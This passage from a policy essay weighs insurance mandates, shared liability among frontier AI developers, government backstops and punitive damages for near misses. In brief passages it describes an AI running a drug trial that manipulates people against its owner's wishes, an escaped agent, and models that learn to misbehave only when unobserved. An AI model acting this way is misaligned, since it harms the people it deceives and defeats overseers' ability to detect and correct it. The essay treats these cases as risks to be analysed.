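The scheme would fully cover a cyberattack as costly as NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide, but it would leave 87% of a $100 billion harm unpaid.

If the law also copied the nuclear cap on liability, some victims could be worse off. People harmed by Anthropic's models could otherwise try to collect from the company's own money, which far exceeds $2 billion. Under the cap, Anthropic would owe $2 billion beyond its insurance, the same as a competitor that had done nothing wrong. Weil opposes such a cap for AI because he wants liability to prevent catastrophes as well as compensate victims.

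*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) proposes that the developer at fault remain liable and that the other developers pay only after its money runs out. In the example of a $100 billion harm, if the developer at fault could pay $40 billion and the other five could pay $2 billion each, victims would receive $51 billion, including the insurance.

Friedman considers exceptions, such as one for a developer close to a safety breakthrough that would be lost if the company failed. This exception could badly weaken the scheme, because every frontier developer would claim to be close to such a breakthrough.

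The promises might also be worth less when victims need them, because a catastrophe that turned the public against AI could leave all six developers short of money at the same time.

### Would rivals inspect one another honestly?

Friedman hopes that developers who share losses will watch each other. They know the technology better than any regulator or insurer, and they could agree on common safety practices and outside audits. His argument is based on incentives, and he has no evidence yet that AI companies would do this.

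Developers would have a financial incentive to inspect their rivals, but a modest one. Suppose each of a developer's five rivals has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a $100 billion harm, and the developer owes $2 billion each time. This would cost the developer $10 million a year on average, so inspections that halved the risk would save it $5 million. That could pay for a basic audit of all five rivals every year, at the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimated. But the same inspections would reduce the expected harm to society by $250 million a year, so developers would still inspect far less than the public would want.

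A developer inspecting a rival might also exaggerate a problem to delay the rival's release, or go easy on a rival that will inspect it next year. Developers would hesitate to let rivals see their research. A mutual with its own permanent staff could avoid some of these problems, because its inspectors wouldn't go back to work for a competitor. If developers lent engineers to the mutual, as Trout suggests, the problems would return.

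Rival companies in a mutual might not publish what they learn about each other. An accident at one would hurt the reputation of the rest, so they have good reason to press each other in private and say nothing publicly. INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspectorate, likewise keeps most of its findings private. But nuclear operators also answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which presumably makes them take INPO more seriously. An AI mutual without such a regulator might have less influence over its members.

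Sharing losses could make developers less candid after an accident. Today, a developer's rivals might be happy to see it lose in court. If each rival had to pay up to $2 billion towards the loss, they would all have a reason to argue that the developer's model didn't cause the harm. Requiring them to give relevant records to an independent investigator would help.

Friedman suggests dividing the cost among developers with a formula based on computing power, model size and revenue. These are easy to check, but they measure a developer's size more than its caution, so a small, reckless company could owe less than a large, cautious one. To reward caution, the formula would have to include the results of evaluations, and someone would need to judge those results fairly.

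### Does a government backstop weaken scrutiny?

In theory, a backstop that starts at $13 billion shouldn't make private insurers less careful, because they still pay the first $1 billion of losses and the developers still pay the next $12 billion. The backstop covers losses above that, which victims would otherwise bear.

The danger is that the government pays for losses that insurers or developers could have borne. CSIS reports that the AIUC coalition cites evidence of moral hazard under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which has the government share the cost of major terrorist attacks, and says that the act works as a subsidy in practice. CSIS therefore wants any federal money for AI to come after the industry's own. It also wants Congress to wait for better data on incidents. Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers, funded the CSIS paper.

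A flat charge for the backstop would create a different problem. Trout's example is the American oil spill fund, which gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel. A careful company pays the same per barrel as a careless one, so the tax gives neither a reason to prevent spills.

Refusing to create a backstop wouldn't fully solve this, because developers may still expect the government to rescue them or compensate victims. A formal backstop would at least let the government set conditions in advance. It could require evaluations, give its own experts access to the results, and charge more when the results are poor. The government would be exposed to $87 billion of the $100 billion harm, so it would have a stronger reason than any insurer to find out how bad an accident could get. But officials wouldn't lose their own money if they were wrong, and they may face pressure to support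 the industry.

Trout would also have insurers work through imagined disasters, as the terrorism programme already requires. He finds that insurers price a danger reasonably well once they know they are covering it, even with little data, but do badly with dangers nobody had considered. These exercises seem useful for frontier AI and cost very little.

Congress would need to define which disasters count. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024, the day before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear the case. A vague definition in an AI law could lead to a similar dispute over far more money.

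### Punishing near misses

No scheme for sharing losses can make a developer pay for a harm that bankrupts the whole industry. Weil would instead have courts act when an AI system does a small amount of harm in a way that shows it could have caused a catastrophe. The court would order the developer to pay for both the harm and the risk it had created. The extra payment would be a form of *punitive damages*, which go beyond compensating the victim.

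In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate those who were harmed. But the system also deceived people against its owner's wishes, and a system better at hiding this might have waited for a chance to do something far worse.

The size of the penalty depends on how many near misses happen for each catastrophe. Suppose one kind of failure leads to 100 near misses for every $1 trillion catastrophe. If courts added $10 billion to the damages in each near miss, developers would pay $1 trillion on average for each catastrophe, even though nobody could collect that much after the catastrophe. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, each penalty would have to be $100 billion, which most developers couldn't pay. Weil accepts that his remedy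 fails if near misses are rare.

Courts would also have to estimate a harm that didn't happen. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about how close an escaped agent came to causing a disaster. American law makes large penalties difficult too. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would satisfy the constitution. If the victims of a near miss lost $10 million, that ratio would suggest a penalty of around $90 million, far less than $10 billion. Some states, including California, don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so the penalty might give the developer's insurer no reason to look for the danger.

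The bigger worry for candid assessment is that a developer facing a $10 billion penalty would have a strong reason to hide its near misses. Aviation encourages reporting instead. Pilots who report their mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA get some protection from punishment, and CSIS says pilots and air traffic controllers send in tens of thousands of reports a year. A compromise might be to sharply reduce the penalty for developers that promptly report a near miss and let outsiders investigate it, and to charge the full penalty to developers that conceal one.

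### Do ordinary precautions prevent catastrophes?

Weil argues that the precautions that reduce ordinary claims also prevent catastrophes. If he is right, it matters much less that insurers can't pay for the largest harms. The weak containment behind the attack on Hugging Face supports his argument.

But an insurer will demand a precaution only up to the point where more of it would cost more than it saves in claims. Suppose basic isolation for test agents costs $2 million a year and saves the insurer $5 million in claims. Stronger isolation costs another $4 million and saves the insurer only $1 million more, though it would also prevent $50 million a year of expected harm above the policy limit. The insurer would demand only the basic version. The public would get some protection against catastrophe but miss most of what it would gain from the stronger version.

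Large and small harms can also need different precautions. An insurer that mostly pays claims over bad chatbot advice would push developers to improve that advice, which would do almost nothing to prevent model theft.

Some precautions could even hide a catastrophic risk. If a developer trains a model to stop misbehaving where people can see it, the model may learn to misbehave only when nobody is watching. Claims may then fall, and the insurer's records would look excellent until the hidden misbehavior caused a catastrophic loss.

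Weil's argument is therefore weaker for models that deceive their developers than for security and containment. Trout's mandate depends less on that argument because it requires insurers to cover named catastrophes directly. But an insurer under his mandate has no financial reason to care how far a disaster's damage exceeds $2 billion.

### Objections to a mandate

*Competition law* normally stops rivals from making agreements that reduce competition, and a mutual would have the leading developers setting terms for each other. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would survive a legal challenge, but would add an explicit exemption to be sure. Trout points out that the McCarran-Ferguson Act already shields insurers from much of federal competition law. That protection doesn't cover boycotts, so a mutual couldn't arbitrarily refuse a new member. It could still charge a newcomer a high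 premium and say the price reflected the newcomer's risk, so a regulator would need to check that claim.

*Smaller developers* might be unable to afford the cover. Weil replies that an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for computing power can pay for the risks it creates, and that a company that can't afford the premium should change what it is doing. His reply is fair if the premium reflects danger, but less so if it mostly reflects the insurer's uncertainty about a new company. Trout's narrow mandate would exempt most small companies, and he would let the required cover grow with a developer's activity. Shared liability is harder to adjust, because a company worth $1 billion can't honestly promise to pay $2 billion.

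Developers might also move abroad. They would still owe damages if they harmed people in a country with strict rules, but Weil admits that courts may struggle to collect from a company with few assets there. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments.

*Insurers might lobby* against stronger liability for AI once they have to pay for it. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby for it, and cites a study of the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. He adds that courts tend to award more when they know a defendant is insured. But the reforms in that study involved many insurers and many industries. A single insurer for frontier AI, owned by some of the richest companies in the world, could have far more influence over the few laws that affect it.

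*Private insurance might displace direct regulation*. Legislators could decide that insurers have the problem under control and never build the government's own expertise. CSIS is also uncomfortable leaving public safety to unelected companies, though it argues that American legislators have often acted too slowly to offer a real alternative. Trout shares the worry about government expertise but thinks insurance and regulation can support each other, because the threat of regulation keeps private inspectors strict and insurers sometimes develop safety measures that the government later requires, as with airbags.

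If near misses prove too rare for punitive damages to work, Weil would consider requiring developers to get approval before release, as drug companies do. The government would then need the expertise that his insurance mandate was supposed to make unnecessary.
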